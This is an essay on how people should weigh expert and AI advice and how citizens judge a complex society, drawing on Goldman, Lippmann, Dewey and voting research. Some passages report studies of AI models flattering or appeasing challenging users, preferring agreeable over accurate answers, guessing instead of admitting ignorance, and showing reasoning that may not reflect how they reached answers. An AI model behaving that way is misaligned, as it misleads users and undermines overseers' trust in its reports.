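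In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was slightly off its predicted position. Newton's theory let them work out that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and roughly where that planet was. In 1846 they looked there and found Neptune. If they had only had Kepler's laws, they could have recorded the error but not explained it.

Theories can also give false warnings. Urbain Le Verrier, one of the astronomers who had predicted Neptune, later attributed a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit to another unknown planet, closer to the sun. Other astronomers searched for it for decades, but it does not exist. Albert Einstein showed in 1915 that the irregularity was a sign that Newton's theory was slightly wrong. London is therefore right that people should test their theories' predictions. But they can at least use a theory to work out what to test before an accident happens.

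London discusses a neural network, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death than others. Patients with asthma in the data did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the network to decide who needed intensive care would have withheld the treatment that made these patients safer.

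The network's record on past patients would not have revealed the danger, because its predictions about them were correct. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model that people could read and adjust. London concluded instead that hospitals should test a system on the exact decision they want it to support. Such a trial would also have exposed the problem, but perhaps only after patients with asthma had died. Doctors could see the danger beforehand, without knowing how the network worked inside, because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse.

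## What makes deference to human experts rational, and whether AI has it

Doctors could see the danger in the pneumonia network because they knew about asthma. Few of their patients could have seen it, so a patient given conflicting recommendations by the network and a doctor would have had to decide which to believe. People had this problem with rival human experts long before AI. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether someone who knows no medicine can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

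In "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), Hardwig wrote that people who rely on an expert trust at least partly blindly. The philosopher Alvin Goldman thought this was too pessimistic. In "Experts" (2001), he asked how a novice who cannot become an expert in the time available could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree.

### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice can look at:

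- *The experts' arguments.* A novice usually can't judge technical claims but can watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves objections unanswered, the one who answers probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies are weaker evidence, because a well-coached witness can give them too.
- *Agreement from other experts.* This counts only if the others reached their opinion at least partly on their own. A thousand followers who believe whatever their guru believes add nothing to the guru's word.
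- *Appraisals by other experts.* These include degrees, licenses and professional ratings.
- *Interests and biases.* Goldman cites an analysis of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports that nonprofit organizations had sponsored, 38 percent reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those that drug companies had sponsored.
- *Track records.* Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone who is there on the day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right.

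Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. They also give us reason to trust experts whose own records nobody has checked. If people who have shown they can repair engines train others, it is reasonable to infer that the trainees can repair engines too. But Goldman admitted that novices often can't get this evidence. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that philosophers should give up on the novice/expert problem and work on making people's trust better founded.

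Most of Goldman's list could apply to AI systems. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes treating an AI as if it were a human adviser, then asking whether any difference between the two affects the question at hand. He thinks the differences don't matter when choosing between two AI systems, because agreement, bias and past accuracy bear on whether any source is likely to be right. Bell is right about the list, but the evidence it calls for is reliable only if the arrangements that produce it work well. A license, for example, is a good sign only if the licensing board tests the right things. So the comparison between AI and human experts depends on whether AI has similar arrangements and how well they work.

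### Character, and how outsiders can judge it

Hardwig argued in 1991 that the reliability of an expert's word depends on the expert's character. The expert has to be truthful, competent, careful, and realistic about how much he or she knows. Reviewers and repeated experiments catch some failures, but in Hardwig's view they cannot replace these qualities, since scientists have to trust the reviewers as well.

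Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that anyone with a high school education and access to the web can judge much of what makes an expert trustworthy. She proposes three tests. For *expertise*, people can look up someone's degrees, publications and standing in the field. They should give much more weight to scientists who are publishing research on the subject than to those from other fields. For *honesty*, they can look for conflicts of interest, plagiarism and misleading quotations. For *epistemic responsibility*, they can look at whether the person answers critics.

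Anderson gives an example of the last test. Someone says that no fossils show one species changing into another, and a paleontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. The first speaker repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can still notice that the speaker hasn't answered the paleontologist.

Anderson tried her tests on climate change, using little more than Wikipedia and its links. She quickly found a survey in which 97 percent of climatologists actively publishing on the subject agreed that human activity contributes significantly to global warming. A petition on the other side had more than 31,000 signatures. When *Scientific American* randomly sampled 30 of the signers who claimed PhDs in climate science, it found one active researcher.

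The tests are easy to use, but people often use them badly. In an experiment Anderson describes, researchers showed people a photograph and the strong academic credentials of a supposed climate expert. When the expert said that global warming was a serious risk, 89 percent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values called the person a trustworthy expert, but only 23 percent of people with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the expert said the risk was low, the figures were 51 and 86 percent, respectively. Both groups apparently judged the expert partly by whether they liked the conclusion, and they might judge an AI system the same way.

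An AI model has no career for a layperson to look up, and it is unclear whether it can be honest or careful in Hardwig's sense. But its developer's employees can be, when they choose how to test the model and what to publish about its failures. Anderson's questions about whether experts have conflicts of interest and answer their critics apply directly to these employees.

### Training and licensing

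A medical student spends years working under doctors who can ask why she chose a treatment. The licensing examination tests only a sample of the tasks she will have to do, but this is usually enough because people who can do those tasks can generally do similar ones.

Developers test AI models on samples too, sometimes with the same examinations, but success on the sample is weaker evidence of success on other tasks. The questions may have been in the model's training data, and a model may do a hard task well and then fail at an easier one. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, warn that users may wrongly generalize from a narrow success to broad competence. They cite a systematic review which found that, of the studies claiming AI had outperformed doctors, only a tiny fraction had a design that could support the claim.

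Ross's proposal to certify opaque models for particular uses would help, and medical imaging already comes fairly close to it, since some systems there do one well-defined task and have gone through rigorous clinical trials. A general-purpose chatbot answers questions about medicine, law and engineering without anything like a license in any of them. Governments are starting by regulating the companies instead. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. An audited developer could still sell a model that gives poor legal advice.

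Human credentials can also mislead. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the scientific evidence for mental health professionals' expertise was far weaker than their credentials suggested. Licensing boards consist mostly of members of the profession, so they are unlikely to catch a mistake that the whole profession makes.

### Open criticism by rivals

Scientists have to answer people who would like to prove them wrong. In 1998 and 1999, three researchers published a reconstruction of Northern Hemisphere temperatures over the past thousand years, which showed a steep recent rise. Two critics of climate science attacked it in 2003. According to Anderson, the National Academy of Sciences then found errors in the reconstruction but confirmed its main result. The criticism still improved the work. One of the original researchers corrected the errors with better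 data, and other scientists found the same pattern by different methods.

Outside researchers and rival companies criticize AI models in much the same way, by finding and publishing their failures. They are good at showing that an answer is wrong, but less able to explain how an opaque model reached it. A user can also object to an answer directly and read the model's reply.

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 2,310 scenarios they wrote, in which a simulated user rejects the model's answer, for example by calling it completely false or telling the model it isn't qualified to give advice. Across 32,340 replies, the models kept their original claim in 65 percent, but apologized to the user, praised the user or otherwise took the user's side in 85 percent. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59 percent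 of those replies left the claim unchanged. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8 percent of cases, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40 percent.

The simulated users gave no evidence for their objections, so a model that kept a correct claim was responding well. The apologies are more of a problem, because people usually take a human expert's apology after an objection as a sign that the objection was good. An apology from one of these models is very weak evidence that it was. Alnasser and colleagues did not study how real users react, so it is unclear how many would be misled.

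Many models also show users a series of reasoning steps that critics might examine, but Lack and colleagues point out that these are often a summary written by a smaller model. Even the full text, they add, may not reflect how the model reached its answer. They argue that the steps make a model look as if it thinks, so people who also believe it knows more than they do may defer to it. They cite research suggesting that even an explanation with random content can increase people's trust in an AI system.

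Their argument is conceptual, not experimental, and they say that visible reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. They still want to discourage people from asking models for reasons. This goes too far, because an argument can be good whether or not it describes how its author reached the conclusion. If a model warns against a drug because it is dangerous for someone with kidney disease, a pharmacist can check that reason, which she couldn't do if the model gave only the warning.

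### Reputation, liability and a stake in the outcome

A doctor who often gives bad advice may lose patients, and other doctors may stop referring people to her. How well reputation discourages bad advice depends on how well the people who spread an expert's reputation can judge her work, and on what they want from her. Goldman gives the example of an expert witness whom defense lawyers hire regularly. To keep her reputation with them, she has to give strong testimony for the defense, whatever the truth is.

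AI companies have reputations, and researchers publish rankings of their models. But a company may replace a model within months, and the new model inherits a reputation it hasn't earned. Users' approval can also be a poor sign of accuracy. Alnasser and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others, which found that AI assistants trained on people's ratings tended to give agreeable answers over accurate ones, partly because the raters tended to prefer them. Human advisers can also do well by flattering their clients, but few have had millions of clients.

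Liability gives experts a reason to be careful even with people who will never recommend them to anyone. A patient can sue a negligent doctor, though fear of lawsuits also leads some doctors to order unnecessary tests. A court can't punish a model, but it can make the developer pay, and the developer can then change the model for everyone. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes suits by eight US state attorneys general, who allege among other things that ChatGPT gave people dangerous medical advice. Liability could work nearly as well on developers as on doctors if developers usually have to pay for harm that better testing would have prevented, but it will do little if their terms of service protect them.

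An expert may also share the danger. Passengers find it reassuring that the pilot is on the plane. Most experts share much less of the danger. A surgeon goes home unharmed after an operation that goes badly, and a financial adviser may earn a commission on an investment that loses money. An AI model has nothing at stake when someone follows its advice. The nearest counterpart is training, in which developers make outputs that score badly less likely, but this happens before the model gives the advice and does not depend on what happens to the person who follows it.

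AI's lack of a stake in its answers can be an advantage. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest because they work without social or economic pressure. But the companies behind them do face these pressures. A company that earns money from advertisements or long conversations has an interest in how its model answers, and a novice would be wise to ask about that interest, as Goldman recommends asking who paid for a drug study.

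### Second opinions that share mistakes

Suppose a patient asks two advisers a yes-or-no question, and each adviser is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of cases. If their errors are correlated, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is each adviser's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that one adviser's mistakes tell us nothing about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always make mistakes together. With a correlation of 0.6, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4 percent.

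| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both advisers are right | 81% | 86.4% |
| Both are wrong | 1% | 6.4% |
| They disagree | 18% | 7.2% |
| Chance that they are right if they agree | 98.8% | 93.1% |

If the advisers' errors are independent, the second adviser disagrees with 90 percent of the first's mistakes, which warns the patient. If their errors are correlated, this falls to 36 percent. Their agreement should then raise the patient's confidence from 90 percent to about 93 percent, compared with almost 99 percent if the errors were independent. The correlated advisers may well seem more impressive because they agree more often.

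A less accurate adviser can give a better second opinion if its errors are independent of the first adviser's. If the first is wrong 10 percent of the time and the second is independently wrong 20 percent of the time, both are right in 72 percent of cases and both are wrong in 2 percent. When they agree, they are right about 97 percent of the time.

Goldman reached a similar conclusion about experts in general. He argued that a second opinion adds something only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. With a correlation of 0.6, the second expert agrees 96 percent of the time when the first is right and 64 percent when the first is wrong, so the second opinion is still worth having. The guru's followers agree with him 100 percent of the time in both cases. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle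 is not true in general and that his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason for doubt is that followers may have chosen their leader well. If ten doctors would all send their own families to the same surgeon, their agreement is good evidence about the surgeon. This reason doesn't apply when someone asks the same model twice, because the second copy did not choose to follow the first.

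Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose wrong answers at random, their wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

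The 60 percent figure is not the same measure as the correlation of 0.6 in the example, because the correlation also depends on how often only one adviser is wrong. The study is more than a year old, and newer models may share fewer mistakes. But the finding is still a serious problem for Ross's plan to establish that opaque models are trustworthy by checking whether several of them agree.

Human experts share mistakes too, as surgeons did about radical mastectomy. Two doctors who learned from the same textbooks do not give independent opinions, and most patients don't know how strongly their doctors' errors are correlated. A doctor and an AI system may be less likely to make the same mistakes than two doctors or two AI systems, so one of each may be the best pair to consult. This works only if the doctor reaches an opinion before seeing the AI's.

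### Admitting ignorance

Hardwig's last requirement was that experts should be realistic about what they know. A good family doctor refers a patient with an unusual rash to a dermatologist. This may lower her prestige a little, but it makes her other diagnoses more believable.

AI models can also decline to answer, and they vary widely in how often they do. Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates models, uses a test called AA-Omniscience to measure how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly. In October and November 2026, the firm reported guessing rates of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for its Gemini 4 Argon.

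Two models can know equally much and still differ in how often the answers they give are right. Suppose each answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly. If one guesses on 59 percent of the other 40, it gives about 24 wrong answers, so about 72 percent of its answers are right. If the other guesses on only 4 percent of them, it gives about 2 wrong answers, and about 97 percent of its answers are right. Real models also differ in how much they know, so guessing rate alone is not enough to choose between them.

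The low rates show that developers can build models that usually admit ignorance, at least about facts. Whether models admit it when giving advice is harder to assess. In the study by Alnasser and colleagues, models that were challenged referred the user to a doctor or another outside authority in 57 percent of replies about health advice, but in only 6 percent of replies to factual questions. A referral may mean that the model has reached the limit of its knowledge, or only that the question was about health. If a model sends almost everyone to a doctor, people who need one can't tell from the reply. Human professionals also recommend other professionals out of habit or to protect themselves, and some never admit ignorance at all.

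### Whether AI can be an authority

Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for someone if it is in a much better position than that person to find the truth about a subject. Many add that an authority must have beliefs and communicate them. Rico Hauswald argues that this is too narrow, because people already defer to things that have no beliefs. According to Bell's account of Hauswald's 2025 article, something is an authority if it indicates the truth so reliably that a person should believe what it indicates. An AI system can then be an authority because of what it does for people, regardless of how it works inside.

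Bell objects that this reduces authority to mere reliability, and would make a tree an authority on its own age because its rings are a reliable guide. But a forester should still believe the rings, so the objection is more about the word "authority" than about what people should believe. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, also deny that AI systems can be genuine experts and allow them only a weak kind of authority in some contexts. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that language models can't be authorities because nobody can hold them accountable. This lack of accountability is a good reason not to treat a model as a colleague, but a weaker reason to ignore one that is nearly always right.

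Lange accepts that some AI systems could be authorities and asks what people should do with their answers. One possibility is to let the AI's answer replace one's own reasons completely. To see the case for this, suppose an AI system is right in 95 cases out of 100 and a doctor in 85. If she follows her own opinion whenever they disagree, she will be right in 85 cases instead of 95. She can do better than the system only by overruling it when she is more likely to be right.

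Lange rejects replacement because an opaque system can seem infallible, and because a doctor who gives up her own reasons may get none in return. He thinks the AI's answer should be one piece of evidence among others. People should normally follow a system that has proved reliable, but hold back in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
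- A human expert or another AI system that is about as reliable disagrees.
- The user has relevant evidence that the system probably did not consider.

The doctors who knew why asthma patients in the data had survived had evidence of the last kind, so this rule is sensible for experts. But in ordinary cases it comes close to the replacement that Lange rejects, because someone who finds none of the four warnings accepts the answer. Patients will rarely know enough to find these warnings. Correlated errors also make disagreement between systems rarer, and so less useful as a warning. Lange hopes that looking for warnings would keep human experts in practice, which is plausible only if they do look. He concludes that few current systems meet the conditions for this sort of deference.

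In *No One Should Trust AI* (2018), published by the United Nations University, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that trust is a relationship between peers, and that AI is a set of techniques for building software, not a peer. In her view, people can trust only other people and their institutions, and they should hold those who build and use AI accountable for what it does. Her argument applies the distinction between trust and reliance to AI, and it has the practical advantage that nobody can escape blame by saying that the system made the decision.

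A patient can't use Bryson's view to decide whether to believe a particular diagnosis, because a company's honesty and accountability don't settle how accurate its system is. But her view is compatible with the others. Lange's conditions help a doctor decide when to rely on a system, and Bryson's argument is about who should answer for it when it fails. Human arrangements serve both purposes, because the doctor who gives the advice can also lose her license over it. With AI, the advice comes from a model but a company bears the consequences, so patients depend on the company to respond by improving the model's answers.

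### Harder to recognize a human expert

AI may also make human experts harder to recognize. A novice who could not follow an argument used to learn something from how well someone made it, because it was difficult to write a detailed, fluent reply without knowing the subject. Now anyone can get such a reply from a chatbot for almost nothing. Goldman had already warned against relying on an expert's manner, citing the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who pointed out that manner is an especially bad guide when people can profit by selling it, as the sophists of ancient Greece did.

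Chatbots weaken Anderson's test of whether someone answers critics. She contrasts a speaker who repeats that there are no transitional fossils with one who replies that two of the supposed whale ancestors were reptiles. The reply is false, but it has the form of a rational answer, so a novice can't fault it without knowing about fossils. Someone with a chatbot can produce such a reply to every objection. Goldman's advice to notice which expert leaves objections unanswered is then much less useful, especially in written debates.

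Agreement among human experts may also become weaker evidence. If ten engineers ask the same model before giving an opinion, they come closer to Goldman's guru and his followers, even if none of them intends it. A novice would still see ten licensed engineers agreeing, and could mistake their opinions for independent ones.

AI can also help people see through a bad argument. A listener could ask a chatbot whether those whale ancestors were really reptiles, and people using AI models found problems in the 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis within hours. But the listener needs some reason to rely on the chatbot. Lack and colleagues report that fewer than 1 percent of people who see a Google AI summary click through to check it against the source. Many of those searches are probably trivial, so this doesn't show how people behave when a lot is at stake.

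Novices can judge some experts by their results, which are harder to fake than arguments. They can see whether a mechanic got the engine running, or whether an eclipse happened on the day an astronomer predicted. They have much less to go on in a field such as economic policy, where results take years to appear and experts disagree about what caused them.

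## Whether citizens can govern a society too complex to follow: Lippmann, Dewey and after

A patient choosing between two doctors can give the decision some thought, but a voter has to judge economic policy, defense, schools and much else at once, mostly from what other people have written. Political theorists have argued since the 1920s about whether people in this position can govern themselves, and several have concluded that citizens need to understand far less than civics textbooks suggest.

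### Pictures of a world nobody can see

Walter Lippmann's *Public Opinion* (1922) opens on an island without a telegraph cable, where a few English, French and German people were living in 1914. The mail steamer came every sixty days. When it arrived in mid-September, the islanders learned that their countries had been at war for more than six weeks, while they had gone on treating one another as friends.

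Lippmann, an American journalist, thought that most people are in the islanders' position most of the time. Political events, he argued, are too distant, numerous and complicated for anyone to know directly, so people act on a simplified picture of the world, which he called a pseudo-environment, even though their actions affect the real one. The Bulwark's *Public Opinion at 100* connects Lippmann's book with the First World War, when he served as an intelligence officer and governments and newspapers spread lies to build support for the fighting.

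People close to power make the same mistake. In September 1919, some US senators read a report that American marines had landed on the Dalmatian coast under British orders. One demanded an investigation. Another asked what would have happened if marines had been killed, and soon the two parties were arguing about whether the landing was legal. They were debating a resolution to find out the facts, but both sides had begun to assume the report was true. A few days later it turned out that the marines had landed at the request of the Italian government.

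Lippmann's remedy was to give officials better information. He proposed a permanent intelligence bureau for each of the ten departments in the US cabinet, staffed by experts who would collect facts and take no part in decisions. The experts would have jobs for life, protected funds, and the right to examine any document and question any official.

He showed how this might work in a dispute over steelworkers' wages. The head of the company says the workers are well paid, and the union leader says they are exploited. A neutral chairman sends for the wage tables, and the union leader then explains that he means only three groups of workers, C, M and X. The chairman compares their pay with official figures for the cost of living and finds that X can afford an average budget but C and M cannot. Both sides dispute the official figures, but they are now arguing about something that evidence could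 settle.

Lippmann wanted to move the burden of weighing expert opinion from ordinary citizens to administrators. Citizens would leave the tables of data to officials and judge the procedure, for example by asking whether the officials had heard the groups concerned.

Lippmann foresaw that the experts might become a bureaucracy that passed on only the facts it thought appropriate, and he hoped to prevent this by keeping them apart from the people who made decisions. Separating them would solve only part of the problem, because choosing what to count already influences decisions. Lippmann wrote that infant deaths often fell after someone published comparative figures on them. Officials would overlook anything a bureau never thought to count, however impartial its staff were.

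### What is left for the public

Lippmann (1925), in *The Phantom Public*, expected even less of voters. He attacked the ideal of the "omnicompetent" citizen, who has an informed opinion on every public question. Lippmann wrote that he could not live up to this ideal himself, although he spent most of his time watching public affairs, and that he had never met a president or a professor of political science who came close. He thought education would not help enough. Students could not learn from a civics textbook whether to spend Thursday thinking about subways in Brooklyn or the Manchurian Railway, and the problems would change before the students grew up.

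Asking people to vote on more things had not worked either. Between 1896 and 1920, American reformers gave voters many more decisions, and turnout in presidential elections fell from about 81 to 52 percent. But this drop is poor evidence that voters were tired of deciding, because Southern states had been driving Black citizens from the polls, and many of the women who could vote for the first time in 1920 did not.

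Lippmann distinguished insiders, who are close enough to a problem to understand it and act, from outsiders, who are not. Everyone is an outsider on most questions. In a railroad strike, the public may be the farmers who ship their crops by rail, and in a dispute over farm tariffs it may include the railroad workers. He rejected the theory that a few people are naturally fit to rule, and thought excellent scientists and manufacturers often talked nonsense about politics.

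In his view, outsiders can only support or oppose insiders. He looked for signs that would let them do this sensibly without understanding the problem:

- *Debate.* Outsiders usually cannot tell who has the better argument, but if they insist on open debate, rival advocates are likely to expose one another's interests.
- *Protest and disobedience.* If many people object to a rule or break it, the rule is not working, even if the objectors are wrong about the remedy.
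- *Inquiry.* When the facts are obscure, outsiders should be most suspicious of the party that is least willing to submit its claims to an investigation.
- *Room for correction.* A new rule deserves support if it comes with ways to interpret it and to amend it by consent, after due notice.
- *Results.* In elections, people should support the party in power when things are going well and the opposition when they are going badly.

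If none of these signs was available, he advised outsiders to stay neutral.

The first sign resembles Goldman's later advice to novices, and it works only if insiders disagree in public. Lippmann admitted that the public does not challenge even absolute power until it provokes a crisis, so someone else must challenge it first. He also admitted that the test of inquiry is no use when every party accepts an inquiry.

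Something like this happened in 1925, the year he published the book. After several workers died making the lead additive for gasoline, the manufacturer suspended sales and accepted an inquiry by the US Surgeon General. The investigating committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. The company had passed Lippmann's test and most drivers saw nothing to protest about, but lead from car exhausts went on harming children for decades.

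Voting by results can also mislead people. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels reported in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that New Jersey's beach communities turned against President Woodrow Wilson in 1916 because sharks had killed four people there that summer. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined the case in 2018 and found little reliable evidence that the attacks had affected the vote. Even if they hadn't, a bad year is a reason to replace a government only if another might have done better.

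### Dewey and the pinching shoe

The philosopher John Dewey reviewed both of Lippmann's books, then answered them at length in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He agreed with much of Lippmann's diagnosis. He opened one chapter, *The Eclipse of the Public*, by remarking that optimism about democracy was under a cloud.

Dewey started from the consequences of people's actions. As emptywheel's *The Public in Dewey's The Public and Its Problems* (2020) explains, two friends who chat about the weather mostly affect only each other, but many actions also affect people who took no part in them. When these indirect effects are serious enough to need controlling, Dewey called the people affected a public, such as the residents of a town downstream from a tannery. He thought modern industry had spread such effects so widely that the people who suffered them could no longer trace the causes or find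 one another, so they were a public but did not yet recognize that they were one.

Dewey's best-known argument against rule by experts is that the person who wears a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it. Experts who are cut off from the public stop hearing what its problems are. Dewey thought they would inevitably become a class with private interests, and that their private knowledge would not be knowledge of society at all.

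Dewey thought citizens needed only to be able to judge what experts' findings meant for their common concerns, not to do the research themselves. He therefore saw the most urgent task as improving "the methods and conditions of debate, discussion and persuasion". He wanted social scientists to publish their findings continuously, writers and artists to present them in ways that held people's attention, and neighbors to talk them over face to face.

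For Dewey, democracy meant more than elections. He wrote in *Search for the Great Community*, another chapter of the book, that democracy has to affect the family, the school, industry and religion as well as the state. Levine, in *democracy as education, education for democracy*, reads him as defining democracy as any process by which a community learns collectively.

The shoe is a good comparison for troubles people can feel. A night-shift nurse knows that the last streetcar leaves before she finishes work, and the planner who drew up the timetable may not. But parents could not feel lead harming their children, and in such cases experts have to discover the trouble as well as the remedy. Dewey could reply that Alice Hamilton and a few other scientists warned about leaded gasoline in 1925, and that better communication might have given them a public. This is plausible, but it assumes that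 people will pay attention to facts if they are presented well enough, which Lippmann doubted. Dewey also described few institutions that would improve communication in this way.

### Whether there was a debate

The label "Lippmann–Dewey debate" came later, and the communication scholar James Carey did most to create it in the 1980s. Dewey wrote in a footnote that he owed ideas throughout his discussion to Lippmann's two books, even where he reached different conclusions. Lippmann seems never to have published a reply.

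Historians disagree about how much Lippmann and Dewey differed. Michael Schudson argued in 2008 that Carey and other writers had invented the idea that Lippmann was an enemy of democracy, and that Lippmann had wanted experts to inform elected representatives, not replace them. In 2009 Sue Curry Jansen called the supposed quarrel a "phantom conflict". But Public Discourse (2012) describes Lippmann as rejecting the idea that a public can be enlightened.

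Schudson is right about the experts, since Lippmann's bureaus would have had no power to decide anything. The critics have a better case about citizens, whom Lippmann told to leave the merits of a question alone. But selective quotation has made Lippmann look more extreme than he was. Dewey, who also wanted a new conception of democracy, called *Public Opinion* perhaps "the most effective indictment of democracy as currently conceived" ever written. A bookseller's page for the book quotes him but omits "as currently conceived".

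### Choosing rulers and staying ignorant

The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave voters an even smaller task in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He defined democracy as a method of choosing rulers, in which politicians compete for votes to win the power to decide. In his view, voters should let a government govern once they have chosen it, and he disapproved even of their bombarding representatives with letters. He thought the typical citizen puts less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge.

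On this view, voters do not need to understand policy, but they must be able to remove their rulers, and removing them has to change something. If a new government depends on the same permanent officials for its information, or on the same algorithm, voters may have replaced only the people who announce the decisions.

Anthony Downs, in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), explained why a sensible voter might choose to remain ignorant. Suppose one party's victory would be worth $10,000 more to her than the other's, and her chance of casting the deciding vote is 1 in 10 million. Learning which party is better is then worth at most

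$10,000 × 1/10,000,000 = $0.001

or a tenth of a cent. Later writers called this rational ignorance. The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins saw the same calculation in ordinary life. According to Newswise (1998), they pointed out that people buy houses knowing little or nothing about the neighbors, because paying attention would cost them more than it was worth.

Downs's argument is weaker for voters who care about other people. If the better party would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, the total is $30 billion, and a 1 in 10 million chance of securing it is worth $3,000. That would justify several evenings of reading. But his reasoning also explains why a company whose profits depend on a tariff is likely to know more about it than customers who each lose a few dollars.

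In "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964), Philip Converse used surveys that had put the same questions to the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question of policy, only about 13 people in 20 were on the same side from one interview to the next, when 10 in 20 would have been by chance. If some people had firm opinions and the others answered as if they were tossing a coin, then s, the share with firm opinions, would satisfy

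s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.65

so s = 0.3. Only 30 percent would have had an opinion for a government to follow.

Achen objected in 1975 that much of this instability came from vague survey questions, which the same person could reasonably answer in different ways. Both explanations are probably partly true. Either way, Converse's results are a problem for anyone who thinks governments should simply carry out what people say they want in surveys.

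### Voting by cue

Voters who know little about a policy may still know who supports it. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, tested this on Californians who had voted in 1988 on five rival car insurance measures. The measures were complicated, and neither major party had taken them up. Campaigners spent more than $80 million, most of it from the insurance industry.

Lupia asked voters what the measures would do and which ones the insurers supported. He treated the insurers' position as a cue, since someone who wanted cheaper insurance could vote against whatever the industry favored. Voters who knew the insurers' position but little about the measures voted almost exactly like voters who knew both, while those who knew neither voted very differently.

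Twenty-five years later, a blogger, jbroad, reanalyzed Lupia's data and found a flaw in his measure of knowledge, which gave people points for leaving wrong answers blank. Someone who skipped every question could in theory have scored 13, and 10 was enough to count as well informed. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the less informed voters and those who knew both the measures and the cue.

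| Measure | Original: cue | Original: no cue | Corrected: cue | Corrected: no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 100 | 0.5 | 27.8 | 8.4 | 31.5 |
| Proposition 101 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Proposition 103 | 0.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 35.8 |
| Proposition 104 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 6.4 | 17.8 |
| Proposition 106 | 2.0 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 35.2 |

After the correction, the cue still made a large difference but no longer eliminated the gap. On all five measures, people with the cue but little knowledge were closer to the best-informed group than people with the knowledge but not the cue. This does not prove that the cue changed anyone's vote, because voters who knew the insurers' position may have differed in other ways.

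A deeper limitation of Lupia's study is that it shows two groups voted alike, but not that either group voted for what it wanted. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, tried to test whether voters did so in San Diego in 2008. They asked 1,002 people leaving the polls about Proposition 7, which would have required California's utilities to get half their power from renewable sources by 2025. The cue was that the utilities opposed it.

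As in Lupia's study, people who knew the cue voted like people who knew the facts. Most people in every group voted in line with their stated views on renewable energy, but those who knew the cue or the facts were no more likely to do so than those who knew neither. The most common mismatch was to favor renewable energy but vote no, perhaps because people reject complicated measures as a precaution. Burnett and colleagues acknowledge that some of these voters may have thought Proposition 7 was a bad way to promote renewable energy. If so, their votes were not mistakes, and the study would underestimate what informed voters knew.

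Cues can also do harm. Lupia's *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (2004) sets out when it makes sense to believe one. If nothing else keeps the speaker honest, the listener must think that the speaker more likely than not shares her interests and may know something useful. She must also be right, or the advice will mislead her. Penalties for lying, or a good chance that someone will check, can replace shared interests. Lupia and McCubbins tested these ideas by having people predict coin tosses for a dollar each, with help from advisers who sometimes earned money when the predictions were wrong.

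Voters in 1988 could use the insurers' position as a cue because they knew what insurers wanted. The insurers tried to prevent this by funding groups that looked like consumer organizations. In his dissertation, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991), Lupia showed that without credible cues, rational voters can choose the outcome they like least, and wealthy interests can exploit this. Rules that require campaigns to reveal their donors therefore help a badly informed voter more than another pamphlet about insurance would.

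### Whether ignorance disqualifies voters

Jason Brennan thinks ignorant voters wrong other people. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he compares the electorate to a jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence. He argues that nobody should have to submit to an incompetent electorate, just as no defendant should have to submit to that jury's verdict. He suggests trying epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, for example by giving extra votes to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge.

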